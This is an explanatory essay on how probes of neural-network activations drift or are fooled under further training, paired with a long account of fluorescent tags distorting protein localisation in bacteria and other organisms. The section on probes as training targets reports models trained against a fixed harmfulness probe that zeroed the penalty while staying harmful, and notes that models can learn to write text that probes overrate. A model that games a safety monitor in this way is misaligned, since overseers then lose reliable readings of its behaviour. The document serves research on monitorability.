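distinguishing state: the probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

A model needs both, because one that always answered 0 would respect state perfectly and distinguish nothing.

They also fine-tuned networks with random initial weights on the same datasets, a control that the supernova experiment lacks. On the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces, a transformer trained on game records scored 0.703 for respecting state, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708. For distinguishing state, the scores were 0.624 and 0.843 respectively. The trained transformer nearly always chose legal moves, but by these measures its training had given it no tendency to generalise by board position.

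The orbit experiment used labels computed from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, and compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model given those quantities directly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states. In the force experiment, an oracle recovered Newton's law from the same data for all five samples, so the data were sufficient for a learner that used the right quantities.

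Fine-tuning doesn't perturb how a model extrapolates afterward in the way it perturbs the readability of force, because that extrapolation is undefined until the model is fine-tuned. The result still depends on the fine-tuning recipe as well as the model, since a different learning rate or number of examples could produce a different extrapolation.

Both findings about the orbital network can be true. A linear probe fitted on thousands of labelled trajectories can find a direction that tracks force, while fine-tuning on a small dataset may never use it. Vafa and colleagues point out that a standard probe can't show which of several readable quantities a model uses. The frozen probe's 0.91 therefore doesn't refute them, but it does show that a model can extrapolate badly and still have information about force in its activations.

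### Old probes on a changed network

A researcher may want to keep using a probe after training the network further. The invented question probe, with W = (0.8, −0.5, 1.0) and b = −0.6, gave the activation (2.0, 0.4, 0.5) a score of 1.3. If further training swaps the first two numbers of every activation, this one becomes (0.4, 2.0, 0.5) and scores −0.78. The old probe now classifies the question as a statement, although the network has lost no information, and swapping the probe's first two weights would restore the score of 1.3.

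Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a real version of this. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Dingeto then ran the same texts through the old and new networks and fitted a matrix A and a vector c so that Ah + c, computed from a new activation h, came close to the old activation. This needed no labels and restored the probes in all nine cases. Applying the old probe to the converted activation gives

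W(Ah + c) + b = (WA)h + (Wc + b),

which is itself a linear probe on the new network. The property had therefore remained linearly readable throughout. Rotation alone repaired about half of the drift, and the rest required stretching some directions more than others, as in the CKA example.

Dingeto also found that training a network to bring its activations closer to a reconstruction made from a text description removed details that a probe had been able to read. Freshly fitted probes could not read them either. An old probe scores low whether the representation has drifted or the details have been lost, so a fresh probe is needed to distinguish drift from loss.

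*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites Shrivastava and Holtzman's finding that probes trained on base models often work on versions later trained to follow instructions. How much fine-tuning degrades a probe's performance depends on the model and the training, so researchers need to measure it each time.

Some of the drop may also be unrelated to what the model learned. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) fitted a probe with a model's original prompt and then adapted the prompt. The probe's F1 score (maximum 1) was between 0.77 and 0.83 on the original activations and between 0.16 and 0.73 on the adapted ones. Padding of the same length, a sham control that adds length without the learned content, lowered the probe's performance similarly. This suggests that a longer prompt is enough to make the probe less accurate.

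A fresh probe is trained on labels, so it might learn the property itself instead of reading it from the network. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter design to check whether a network still represents symbols produced by a rule that fine-tuning deleted. It fits the probe only on inputs that use the rules the network kept, then tests it on inputs that use the deleted rule. The probe can succeed only if the network still represents both kinds of input in the same way.

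### Probes as training targets

Some researchers change a network on purpose to alter a probe's score, whereas the changes described so far were side effects of measurement or further training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used linear probes to make Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, respond less offensively to toxic online comments. They fitted each probe to 500 of the model's responses, which a separate text classifier had labelled as toxic or harmless. The input to each probe was the layer 20 activations, averaged over the response.

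They tried two training methods:

- In the preference method, the model wrote five responses to each comment. The probe picked the least and the most toxic, and training made the first more likely relative to the second.
- In the penalty method, the model learned to predict the text of toxic comments while paying a penalty for activations that the probe considered toxic. The loss was L = L_text + λp, where p is the probe's estimated probability of toxicity and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

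The penalty method sends the probe's gradient into the network, which Alain and Bengio deliberately prevented. In the preference method, the probe scores responses using the original model's activations, and the model then learns from pairs of texts, so no gradient passes through the probe.

After training the model against probes, Wehner and Fritz measured AUROC with three kinds of probes: those used in the training, held-out probes fitted to other data from the original model, and probes retrained on the new model's activations. Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic.

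| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic text, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

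With the penalty method, the single training probe scored 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. A retrained probe scored 0.973, so toxicity was as easy to read as before, but along a somewhat different direction. Using ten probes helped the held-out score with the preference method but not with the penalty method. Wehner and Fritz conclude that such ensembles are largely unnecessary if researchers can retrain a probe afterwards.

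These differences are small for an experiment with a single random seed. The toxicity rates come from 100 comments, so 38% and 35% differ by three responses. After training with the text classifier, the retrained probes unexpectedly scored below the held-out ones, although a probe fitted to the current activations should have the advantage. The retrained probes may have had too few toxic responses to learn from, in which case the 0.770 reflects the probe's limited training data more than the network.

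Wehner and Fritz were surprised that the probe-based preference method kept toxicity more readable than the classifier-based one. They suggest that the model has to preserve the probe's features to tell good responses from bad. But the model sees only pairs of texts in both versions, which differ only in whether the probe or the classifier picked the texts. Different texts could produce different activations, though noise is a simpler explanation until someone repeats the experiment.

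AUROC can also stay the same when a probe's accuracy at a fixed threshold falls. Suppose two toxic responses score 2 and 1, and two harmless ones score −1 and −2. If training lowers every score by 3, the order is the same and AUROC is still 1, but a probe with its threshold at zero now labels all four harmless. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy.

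*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found a much larger shift when models were trained against a fixed probe. The penalty fell to zero while an independent rating of the responses' harmfulness stayed above 0.40. The activations had moved across the probe's boundary, so its reading changed although most of the behaviour it was meant to measure did not. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmfulness fell, and fresh linear probes on the resulting models had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. These fresh probes were trained on a fixed collection of harmful and harmless texts, so their scores show that the models still distinguish such texts when reading them, but are weaker evidence about the responses the models write.

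Training can also make a property easier to read. Dingeto attached linear classifiers, called heads, to a network during training and added their loss to the network's own, so that the network learned to keep chosen facts available. In Pythia-160M, the facts were whether particular words occurred in the text. Independent probes then had AUROCs of 0.95 or more, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the heads. But with 512 words to track, one version of the head reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", which is nearly always right for a rare word. Independent probes could not recover the facts in that case, and Dingeto fixed the problem by giving the rare cases more weight. The reported results come only from independent probes, because a head trained together with the network could adapt to it.

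### Scoring text with a frozen copy

The preference method of Wehner and Fritz used activations only from the original model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) kept this separation during reinforcement learning, a longer process in which the model being trained continually writes new text. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims. For each suspect claim, the model wrote a correction or retraction, which a frozen copy of the original model then processed. Probes on the copy's activations estimated whether the response had dealt with the problem, and training made highly rated responses more likely.

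If y is the text and h₀(y) is the frozen copy's activation on reading it, the probe's part of the reward is

reward = g(h₀(y)).

In this formula, the trained model's weights can affect the reward only by changing y, so drift in the model's own activations can't alter the score of a given text. The model can still learn to write text that the copy's probes overrate. Prasad and colleagues also had the original model judge whether responses were legible and on topic, and acknowledge that more training might defeat the protection.

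The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Training alone accounted for 10 points of this reduction, and the rest came from the corrections, mostly from inserting them into the text while the model was still writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for the probes and judged these results, so any systematic mistake it made could have affected both the labels and the results. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand.

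Keeping a second, frozen copy of a model takes a lot of memory, so one experiment tested whether the probes would work on the trained model instead. For each claim, the probes were used to select the best of 32 generated responses, based on activations from either the frozen copy or the trained model. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same. This comparison used one seed, and it tests whether the probes select equally good responses, which they could do even if all their scores had shifted.

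A separate probe for detecting false claims had to run on the trained model. It found 56% of them, and 85% of its detections were correct. In earlier tests on the original model, its AUROC was 0.94, but those tests also supplied the start and end of each claim, so comparing the figures doesn't isolate the effect of the model's training on the probe's performance.

Probes on the frozen copy give a stable measurement of the trained model's text, but they don't measure the trained model's own activations. If training changed how the model represents a false claim without changing its text, the probes would return the same score as before.

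## The fluorescent tag that made MreB form helices

Prasad and colleagues could read activations from both the trained model and a frozen copy of the original. Biologists find the equivalent comparison harder, because a protein without a fluorescent tag is invisible under a fluorescence microscope. Partly for this reason, biologists spent several years mistaking a tag's effect on the bacterial protein MreB for the protein's natural arrangement.

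Many bacteria, including *Escherichia coli*, are rods about a micrometre wide. A rigid wall holds their shape, and the protein MreB guides the enzymes that add material to the wall. *E. coli* cells without MreB grow into spheres with weak walls and tend to burst. MreB forms filaments, as does the related protein actin in animal and plant cells.

Long filaments seemed to explain how MreB, a protein a few nanometres across, could help shape a cell hundreds of times larger. A filament that wound around the inside of the cell from one end to the other could guide the wall-building enzymes along its length (Errington and Wu, 2017, *Cell Cycle Machinery in Bacillus subtilis*). Early fluorescence images of the rod-shaped bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* appeared to show such helices. In 2003, images of *E. coli* with a yellow tag on MreB showed coils running the length of the cell. Biologists went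 on to use helices in models of how bacteria move, tell one end of the cell from the other, and separate the copies of their chromosome, since a fibre as long as the cell could, in principle, serve as a track for moving DNA.

In 2011, three groups instead saw short filaments or patches of MreB moving around the cell's circumference. The movement stopped when wall synthesis stopped, which suggested that MreB follows the wall-building enzymes at least as much as it leads them. But these results didn't explain why the yellow helices had looked so convincing.

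### The same protein with and without the tag

Swulius and Jensen (2012), in *The Helical MreB Cytoskeleton in Escherichia coli MC1000/pLE7 Is an Artifact*, used electron cryotomography to examine the strain that had produced the helices. This method takes electron microscope images of rapidly frozen cells from many angles and combines them into a three-dimensional image. It can show filaments whether or not they carry a tag.

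They compared three kinds of cells. The first had yellow fluorescent protein (YFP) attached to MreB's N-terminus, the end of the protein that a cell makes first. The second made extra MreB without a tag. The third had a red fluorescent protein, mCherry, inserted into a loop in the middle of MreB.

| Tag on MreB | Amount of MreB | Helices |
|---|---|---|
| YFP at the N-terminus | Raised with 20 µM of inducer | Yes |
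| None | Raised to the same level with 1 mM of inducer | No |
| mCherry in an internal loop | Set by the gene's natural controls | No |

The cells received the inducer IPTG, which switches on the added gene, for two hours. The untagged cells needed 50 times the dose to reach the same protein level. If Swulius and Jensen had given both groups the same dose, the groups would have differed in both the tag and the amount of MreB. For scale, the online database EcoliWiki lists about 17,000 natural MreB molecules per cell in the parent strain during slow growth.

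The untagged cells show that a large amount of MreB doesn't produce the helices by itself. It was reasonable to suspect that it might, because proteins that form filaments may form more or longer ones when more protein is available.

The red-tagged cells show that a fluorescent tag doesn't always produce helices. They are weaker evidence for Swulius and Jensen's conclusion that the tag's position caused the helices, because the red-tagged and yellow-tagged cells also differed in the fluorescent protein used and the amount of MreB. *Studying Biomolecule Localization by Engineering Bacterial Cell Wall Curvature* describes the red strain as producing functional tagged MreB under its natural regulation, whereas the yellow strain produced extra MreB. A better test would put YFP in the internal loop and raise the tagged protein to the same level as in the yellow strain.

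Electron cryotomography also showed helices in the yellow-tagged cells, so the helices in the fluorescence images were real structures, not artifacts of the light microscope. The tag had therefore perturbed the cells, and a better light microscope would only have shown the helices more sharply.

### Why the N-terminus matters

The best evidence that the tag's position was to blame comes from research on how MreB attaches to the cell membrane. *Direct Membrane Binding by Bacterial Actin MreB* describes a test in *E. coli* cells that lacked the gene for MreB and two neighbouring genes. The experimenters restored the two neighbours and added different versions of MreB. The cells became rod-shaped again with normal MreB but stayed misshapen with a version that lacked the short N-terminal stretch that binds the membrane. A version with two amino acids changed elsewhere in the protein also restored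 the rod shape.

Errington and Wu think a fluorescent protein at this end probably covers the membrane-binding stretch. The tagged MreB would then assemble inside the cell instead of against the membrane. This is an inference, since covering the stretch is not the same change as removing it, but it fits where the helices appear in the tomograms.

The comparison with untagged MreB also has a weakness. Membranes have high contrast in electron cryotomography, so a thin filament lying against one is hard to see. The tag may have made MreB filaments easier to detect by keeping them off the membrane, in which case untagged filaments could be present but hidden.

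A year earlier, *Long helical filaments are not seen encircling cells in electron cryotomograms* had reported no helical filaments longer than 80 nanometres near the inner membrane in six rod-shaped species. To check that the method could detect MreB, the study located fluorescent MreB in frozen cells with a light microscope and found bundles at the same places in the tomograms. But those bundles were in the cell's interior. The study's automated search could not detect filaments touching the membrane, where natural MreB is most likely to be, so the check did not cover them.

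The tomograms are therefore strong evidence that untagged MreB doesn't form the thick interior bundles seen with the yellow tag, but weaker evidence that it forms no long filaments. Errington and Wu report that later, sharper light microscopy of *B. subtilis* showed fairly long filaments under some conditions, though these moved almost straight around the cell instead of winding along it.

### Why antibody staining seemed to agree

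Biologists had already checked the helices against untagged MreB using immunofluorescence. In this method, antibodies carry a dye to the natural protein, usually in cells killed and fixed in place with chemicals. Margolin (2012), in *The Price of Tags in Protein Localization Studies*, recalls that the immunofluorescence images didn't differ significantly from the helical pattern, so nobody questioned the images of living cells.

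The antibody images showed patches, which many researchers read as parts of a helix. This is easy to do because the cell is small relative to the microscope's resolution. *Shedding light on biology of bacterial cells* (Schneider and Basler, 2016) gives the resolution of an ordinary fluorescence microscope as 200 to 250 nanometres across the image and 500 to 700 in depth. A cell 1,000 nanometres wide therefore has room for only four or five distinguishable spots from side to side, and patches on its near and far sides can blur together. A few patches that happen to lie on a diagonal can look like one turn of a coil.

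Swulius and Jensen found that the yellow helices were clearly different from the patches in the red-tagged cells, even under a standard light microscope. They recommended reconsidering the many published cases in which researchers had interpreted patches as helices.

The two lines of evidence were wrong for different reasons, but each made the other more believable. The yellow tag created real helices, while in the antibody images researchers saw helices that weren't there. Antibody staining was a good control because it needed no tag, but it could have exposed the problem only if researchers had compared the two patterns strictly, for example by measuring how far each bright band continued without a gap.

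Margolin suggests other reasons why the helical model persisted. The idea of a stable scaffold that organised wall growth was aesthetically satisfying. Researchers had often suspected that tags misplaced proteins, but a paper needed more proof than a failure to reproduce a published pattern to call it an artefact.

### Can the tagged protein do the job?

In a complementation test, a researcher removes the natural gene and checks whether the tagged protein can replace the natural one. Ouzounov, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) report in *MreB helical pitch angle determines cell diameter in Escherichia coli* that the yellow fusion fails this test.

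The failure was easy to miss because the cells didn't depend on the yellow-tagged protein. *E. coli (pLE7, 20 uM IPTG)* (2011), the public record of one of the tomograms, notes that the cells had the natural MreB gene on their chromosome and the tagged version on a plasmid, a separate ring of DNA. The natural protein could keep the cell rod-shaped while the tagged one formed helices, so a healthy-looking cell was poor evidence that the tagged protein worked.

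Passing the functional test isn't enough either. The red fusion keeps cells alive without natural MreB, but Ouzounov and colleagues found that the cells often had the wrong shape, which a researcher who checked only survival would have missed. According to Margolin, functional tagged relatives of MreB in *B. subtilis* also seemed to form helix-like filaments, so a functional test alone would not have ruled out the helical model there.

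The right position for a tag can also differ between species. In *B. subtilis*, MreB can still function with green fluorescent protein at its N-terminus. In *Live imaging of bacterial actin MreBs from Spiroplasma causing helicity switching*, Tanaka, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) tried fluorescent proteins or peptides at 16 positions in a related protein, MreB4, which helps a minimal synthetic bacterium swim. None of the resulting cells could move. The researchers suggest that MreB4 may touch other proteins at so many points that a tag interferes at any position.

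Researchers can also dilute the tagged protein with untagged protein. *Polymerization of Bacillus subtilis MreB on a lipid membrane reveals lateral co-polymerization* did this with purified MreB outside the cell. A 0.1 µM solution of yellow-tagged MreB formed no long filaments, but adding 10 µM of untagged MreB, along with magnesium or calcium, produced long ones. They looked the same as filaments made entirely from tagged protein, although only about 1% of the MreB carried a tag. Replacing the yellow tag with a small chemical dye gave filaments of similar size. The tag is therefore unlikely to have caused the filaments, at least in this species and outside the cell. Dilution doesn't always prevent distortion, since yellow-tagged MreB formed helices in *E. coli* even with natural MreB present.

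### A green tag in the internal loop

Ouzounov and colleagues looked for a better tag because mCherry can make proteins it is attached to clump together. They kept the tag in the same internal loop but tried nine other fluorescent proteins in place of mCherry. Most failed to restore the rod shape. The best was msfGFP, a green fluorescent protein engineered not to form pairs. They replaced the natural gene on the chromosome with this fusion and kept the gene's natural controls, so every MreB molecule in the cell carried the tag.

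They call this fusion "minimally perturbative" on the basis of two comparisons with untagged cells:

- **Growth.** Both strains doubled in 19, 17 and 28 minutes in three different growth media.
- **Shape.** The tagged cells were equally rod-shaped but slightly wider, with an average diameter of 934 nanometres compared with 893.

The difference in width, the property they wanted to study, is about 5%. That is small next to the range of 790 to 1,700 nanometres that they produced with mutations and a drug that acts on MreB. But they note that bacterial diameter varies by only a few per cent within a population, so the tag's effect is about as large as the natural variation.

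Their main finding lets us estimate how much this matters. They measured the angle between each MreB filament and the long axis of the cell, where 90° means a hoop straight around the cell. As cells became wider, the average angle fell from about 93° to 84°. If that 9° drop is spread evenly over the 910-nanometre range of widths, the tag's extra 41 nanometres would correspond to about 0.4°, which is less than the 1° uncertainty in their measurement for the unmutated strain. This rough calculation assumes that angle changes with width in the same way for the tag as for the mutations and the drug.

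In that strain the average angle was 91°, a slight right-handed tilt. At that angle, a filament circling a cell 934 nanometres wide would advance only about 50 nanometres along it per turn, so it would look much more like a hoop than the coils in the old images. Ouzounov and colleagues had earlier measured a left-handed tilt with the yellow fusion, and they trust the new result more because the green fusion works. But the evidence for a right-handed tilt is weak (p = 0.08 for the difference from 90°).

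Growth and shape are less useful for judging filament length. Filaments with the green tag averaged 500 nanometres, about a sixth of the way around the cell, whereas the tomograms had shown no helical filaments longer than 80 nanometres. Ouzounov and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that electron cryotomography can detect thin filaments near a membrane. But average filament length in their own mutants ranged from 328 to 690 nanometres and did not correlate significantly with cell width. A tag could therefore change filament length considerably without changing cell width, and neither of the two comparisons would necessarily reveal it.

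## Clp protease clusters and how often tags mislead

A better check on a tag than growth rate or cell width is to measure something that would have to change if the pattern seen with the tag were natural. Landgraf, Okumus and colleagues (2012) did this for the Clp proteases of *E. coli* in *Segregation of molecules at cell division reveals native protein localization*, by measuring how a dividing cell shares out its proteins.

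Proteases are enzymes that break down other proteins. In the protease ClpXP, ClpX, a ring of six identical subunits, recognises a protein and unfolds it, and ClpP, a barrel of 14 identical subunits, cuts it up. When biologists attached fluorescent tags to these subunits in several species of bacteria, they often saw a bright cluster, usually near one end of the cell, instead of an even glow. Some proposed that bacteria confine protein breakdown to particular places.

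### How a cluster would divide

Suppose a cell has 100 protease complexes and splits down the middle. If the complexes are spread evenly and move independently, each has a 50% chance of ending up in the left-hand daughter. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution, with

mean = 100 × ½ = 50

standard deviation = √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5.

The left-hand daughter would get between 40 and 60 complexes in about 95% of divisions. If all the complexes sat in one cluster, one daughter would get 100 and the other none. If the cell had m equal clusters and each went to a random side, the standard deviation of the left-hand daughter's count would be 50/√m, which is 50 for one cluster, 25 for four, and 5 for 100 separate complexes.

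To find out how untagged complexes divide, the researcher gives the cell a fluorescent reporter protein that the protease degrades, stops the cell from making more of it, and watches the light fade in each daughter. As long as there is too little reporter to keep every complex busy, the amount left after time t is

R(t) = R₀ e^(−kNt),

where R₀ is the starting amount, N the number of complexes and k a constant. Here is what would remain after 40 minutes if 50 complexes took 20 minutes to destroy half the reporter (an invented figure):

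| Complexes in the two daughters | Reporter left |
|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 25% and 25% |
| 55 and 45 | 22% and 29% |
| 100 and 0 | 6% and 100% |

Sister cells suit this comparison because they have just divided from one cell and so start with nearly the same concentration of reporter. The researcher must compare them early, since a daughter born without the protease will soon make its own. Other proteases may also degrade some of the reporter, so the 100% in the last row would be lower in practice.

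Landgraf and colleagues concluded from the variability between cells after division that untagged Clp proteases are spread uniformly through *E. coli*, so the tags caused the clusters.

An even split doesn't rule out every kind of cluster. A cell with one cluster at each end would give one to each daughter, and their activities would match. The test is strongest against the arrangement usually seen in tagged cells, a single cluster that only one daughter can inherit. It also measures only working protease, so it would miss a cluster of inactive complexes.

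### Why some tags made clusters

Landgraf and colleagues also attached a series of fluorescent proteins to Clp subunits and looked for clusters.

| Pattern | Fluorescent proteins |
|---|---|
| Clusters in most cells | sfGFP, Venus, mCherry, mCherry2 |
| Intermediate clustering | mKate2, TagRFP-T |
| Mostly even, with clusters in a few cells | mVenus, mYPet |
| Weak signal, with occasional dim clusters | mTagBFP, mEos2 |
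| No clusters, but a very dim signal | PS-CFP2, rsFastLime, GFP(−30) |
| Essentially even | mGFPmut3, Dronpa, Dendra2 |

The dim tags provide little evidence, because a faint cluster would be easy to miss. Tags can also change how much protein a cell makes, which could affect clustering.

The worst tags barely stick to each other when cells make them on their own. They are monomers, meaning single molecules, or they form pairs only weakly. The trouble starts when the target has many subunits, because each complex then carries many tags. Suppose a complex has f tags, each able to pair with one tag on another complex, and at any moment a fraction p of all tags are paired. Following one link to a new complex leads to f − 1 other tags, and those lead on average to p(f − 1) further complexes. The cluster keeps growing if

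p(f − 1) > 1.

Molecules with one tag each can only form pairs. With the six tags of a ClpX ring, clusters can keep growing once more than 20% of tags are paired. With the 14 tags of a ClpP barrel, about 8% is enough. This rough calculation ignores links that loop back into the same cluster, so the real thresholds would be higher, but it agrees with Landgraf and colleagues' finding that tags generally caused more clusters on ClpP than on ClpX. The difference was especially clear for mYPet, as expected for a tag whose paired fraction lies between the two thresholds.

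*StayGold variants for molecular fusion and membrane-targeting applications* uses this artefact as a test by fusing a fluorescent protein to PB1, a protein domain that assembles with copies of itself. If the fluorescent protein also self-associates, the two kinds of contact link the molecules into glowing droplets. The paper also confirmed that a single amino acid change, A206K, makes tags derived from jellyfish GFP more monomeric. mVenus is Venus with this change, and of the two, only Venus caused clusters in most cells when fused to Clp proteins.

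Landgraf and colleagues then took five other proteins that biologists had reported to form clusters and retagged them with the most monomeric fluorescent protein they had tested. The results suggested that tags had caused those clusters too. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Clp, because a changed pattern shows that at least one of the two tags is misleading but doesn't show which.

Some later claims about Clp still depend on a single tag. *Staphylococcus aureus ClpX localizes at the division septum* (2019) reports that ClpX tagged with eYFP formed a single cluster in 51% of cells, close to the wall that grows between dividing cells. The cluster seemed to appear in only one of the two daughters. An artificial cluster that can't split would produce the same pattern, and the usual eYFP lacks the A206K mutation. The cluster could still be real, since *S. aureus* might arrange its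 proteases differently from *E. coli*. But if the pattern is natural, about half of untagged cells should have little or no ClpX activity, which could be tested with a reporter protein that ClpX helps degrade.

### What a tag swap can and can't show

Agreement between tags is weak evidence that both are right, because they can share a flaw. GFP comes from a jellyfish, and red fluorescent proteins such as mCherry come from corals and anemones, yet sfGFP and mCherry gave the same wrong result for Clp proteins. Both tags tend to self-associate, and the target's many subunits amplified that tendency.

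An even glow can also be wrong, because some proteins naturally gather in one place. Stockmar, Feddersen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization of sample preparation and green color imaging*, tagged DivIVA, a protein that forms a band where *B. subtilis* divides. The band appeared in the expected place with mNeonGreen, but with Dronpa and mGeosM much of the protein moved to the cell's ends or formed spots. Dronpa had been one of the best tags for Clp, so a tag that works well on one protein may not suit another. Even the mNeonGreen cells were slightly longer than normal, a milder form of what happens when *B. subtilis* has no DivIVA.

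Whether a fluorescent protein counts as monomeric also depends on where it is tested. Manufacturers and researchers often run the purified protein through a column that sorts molecules by size, where conditions are less crowded than in a cell. *Polyglutamine toxicity assays highlight the advantages of mScarlet for imaging* notes that TagRFP and mRuby2 pass this test but still tend to form groups in living mammalian cells. *I see the light! Fluorescent proteins suitable for cell wall/apoplast targeting* reports bright aggregates of sfGFP, Gamillus and TagRFP in leaf cells. All three are monomeric in the test tube, though the plant protein attached to them may have contributed to the aggregation. mNeonGreen, which worked well as a tag for DivIVA, aggregated when worms made large amounts of it in their neurons, according to *mNeonGreen aggregates when overexpressed in C. elegans neurons* (2024).

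Swapping one fluorescent tag for another can reveal a measurement error as well as a change in the cell. Stockmar and colleagues imaged ParB, a protein that helps organise the bacterial chromosome, using a method that builds a sharp image by locating individual glowing molecules. With the tag mEos3.2, each bright spot of ParB resolved into several smaller ones, as an earlier study using another kind of microscope had suggested, but the spots stayed whole with mNeonGreen. The cells grew normally with either tag, and ordinary microscopy showed ParB in the expected places.

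Neighbouring mNeonGreen molecules often lit up at the same moment, and the software treated their combined light as one molecule and put it in the wrong place. Stockmar and colleagues discarded the early frames, where this happened most, and any blurs too wide to come from one molecule. The smaller spots then appeared in the mNeonGreen images too. So the tag had not changed ParB's arrangement, but it had contributed an error to the images that different data processing could correct. No processing could have corrected the Clp images, because the clusters, like the MreB helices, were physically present in the cells.

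### Errors that a picture of location misses

A tagged protein can be in the right place and still be abnormal. In *EYFP fusions to HD-Zip IV transcription factors enhance their stability*, Subedi and Schrick (2022) studied GL2, a protein that switches genes on and off in the surface cells of the plant *Arabidopsis*. They attached either EYFP or a much smaller peptide tag (FLAG or HA), treated seedlings with a drug that stops protein production, and measured how much GL2 remained. GL2 had a half-life of about 6.5 hours with the FLAG tag and about 22 hours with the HA tag. With EYFP, the amount of GL2 stayed stable for all 24 hours.

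If a cell makes a protein at a constant rate s and the protein has a half-life t½, the amount settles at

s × t½ / ln 2,

so a tag that doubles the half-life also doubles the amount. Neither small tag tells us the natural half-life of GL2, since they differ from each other by a factor of three. The HA version also used a different promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how much protein the plant makes. EYFP and FLAG shared a promoter, which makes theirs the fairer comparison.

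The EYFP version passed the usual tests. It went to the nucleus, where GL2 belongs, and could restore the leaf hairs of plants that lacked the natural gene. But about 10% of the EYFP plants (roughly four of 41) had leaves that curled downwards, compared with none of the 37 FLAG plants. If the tag made no difference, all four would still fall in the EYFP group about 7% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The curly leaves also had significantly more tagged GL2 than flat leaves with the same tag, which is more persuasive. Separating the effect of the extra protein from that of the tag would require untagged GL2 at the same level, the kind of control that Swulius and Jensen used for MreB.

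In yeast, the apparent location of the protein Hsp104 varied with the tag. Hsp104 breaks up clumps of damaged proteins, and researchers use it to see where the clumps are. In *Comparison of endogenously expressed fluorescent protein fusions behaviour for protein quality control*, Schneider, Wollman and colleagues (2021) tagged Hsp104 at its natural gene with one of four fluorescent proteins at a time. They measured the share of the light that came from the nucleus and the share of cells that had cleared their clumps an hour after a heat shock.

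| Tag | Light from nucleus | Cells without clumps after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| mScarlet-I | 7.3% | Almost 100% |
| GFP | 9.8% | 30–40% |
| mNeonGreen | 11.4% | 30–40% |
| mGFP | 12.1% | 30–40% |

By eye, Hsp104 seemed to be outside the nucleus with the first two tags and partly inside it with the others. But the difference between GFP and mNeonGreen is only 1.6 percentage points, about one standard error. The difference between mScarlet-I and mGFP is better supported, at nearly three standard errors.

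All the strains grew at the same rate, including one with no Hsp104, so growth under ordinary conditions could not have revealed a broken fusion. Survival after severe heat was a better test, because yeast without Hsp104 died. Cells with mScarlet-I survived as well as untagged cells, while those with the three green tags recovered less well.

Heat survival, like the division test for Clp, can be measured without seeing the protein, so researchers can compare tagged cells directly with untagged ones. By this measure, mScarlet-I was the least disruptive of the four tags. It may still have side effects, since clumps reappeared in about 30% of mother cells by 90 minutes. Neither column of the table can include a value for untagged Hsp104, because both measurements depend on the tag's light.

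### How common are such errors?

One of the larger sets of comparisons comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila*. In *A genome-wide resource for the analysis of protein localisation in Drosophila*, Sarov, Barz and colleagues (2016) added a tag containing sfGFP to about 10,000 fly genes in bacteria and made living flies with 880 of those constructs. They tested small groups of these flies in three ways.

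| Test | Normal | Which proteins they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Location, compared with untagged flies | 7 of 8 | Clear pattern with the tag, and a reliable antibody |
| Amount, compared with the natural protein | 2 of 3 | A working antibody |
| Can the tagged gene replace a missing one? | 31 of 46 | Well-studied genes whose loss has obvious effects |

For the location test, Sarov and colleagues first stained tagged flies with antibodies against the tag and against the protein itself. The two patterns overlapped closely in all eight lines. But each fly also had the natural protein, and if the tagged protein dragged it into the wrong place, the patterns would still agree. So they also stained flies without the tag, and found one abnormal line that the first comparison had missed. In that line, the muscle protein myosin was too spread out in the flight muscles.

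The tag may not have caused even this failure. The tagged genes were added to the fly's own two copies, so the abnormal line had four copies of the myosin gene, and flight muscles are sensitive to the balance between myosin and actin. Sarov and colleagues suggest that an imbalance between the two caused the defect. Tags may not explain all the failures in the replacement test either. Of the 15 genes that failed, 10 code for proteins that control other genes. Such genes often have distant control regions, and the piece of DNA that carried the tagged copy may have been too short to include them.

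One abnormal line in eight is 12.5%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 53%. That interval also assumes a random sample of tagged proteins, and these eight were not chosen at random. Reliable antibodies existed for only about 450 fly proteins, out of more than 13,000 genes. Proteins with antibodies tend to be abundant and well studied, so researchers are more likely to know where a tag will do little harm. Choosing lines with a clear pattern also excludes any in which the tag made the protein unstable and too faint to see. Sarov and colleagues examined 115 randomly chosen lines in the ovary and detected no signal in 24. Many of those genes may be inactive there, but a tag that destroyed the protein would give the same result.

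Landgraf and colleagues' sample has the opposite bias, because they chose the five proteins they retagged for having clusters, the pattern that sticky tags produce. We therefore can't use their results to estimate how often tags mislead in general.

The choice of which proteins to check can move the measured error rate far from the true one, even when every check is correct. Suppose biologists tag 1,000 proteins and the tag misplaces 100 of them, a true error rate of 10%. One group checks the 100 proteins for which good antibodies exist and finds 3 errors, a rate of 3%. Another group checks only the 50 proteins that form clusters. The tag causes the clusters in 40 of them and the other 10 cluster naturally, so this group reports an error rate of 80%.

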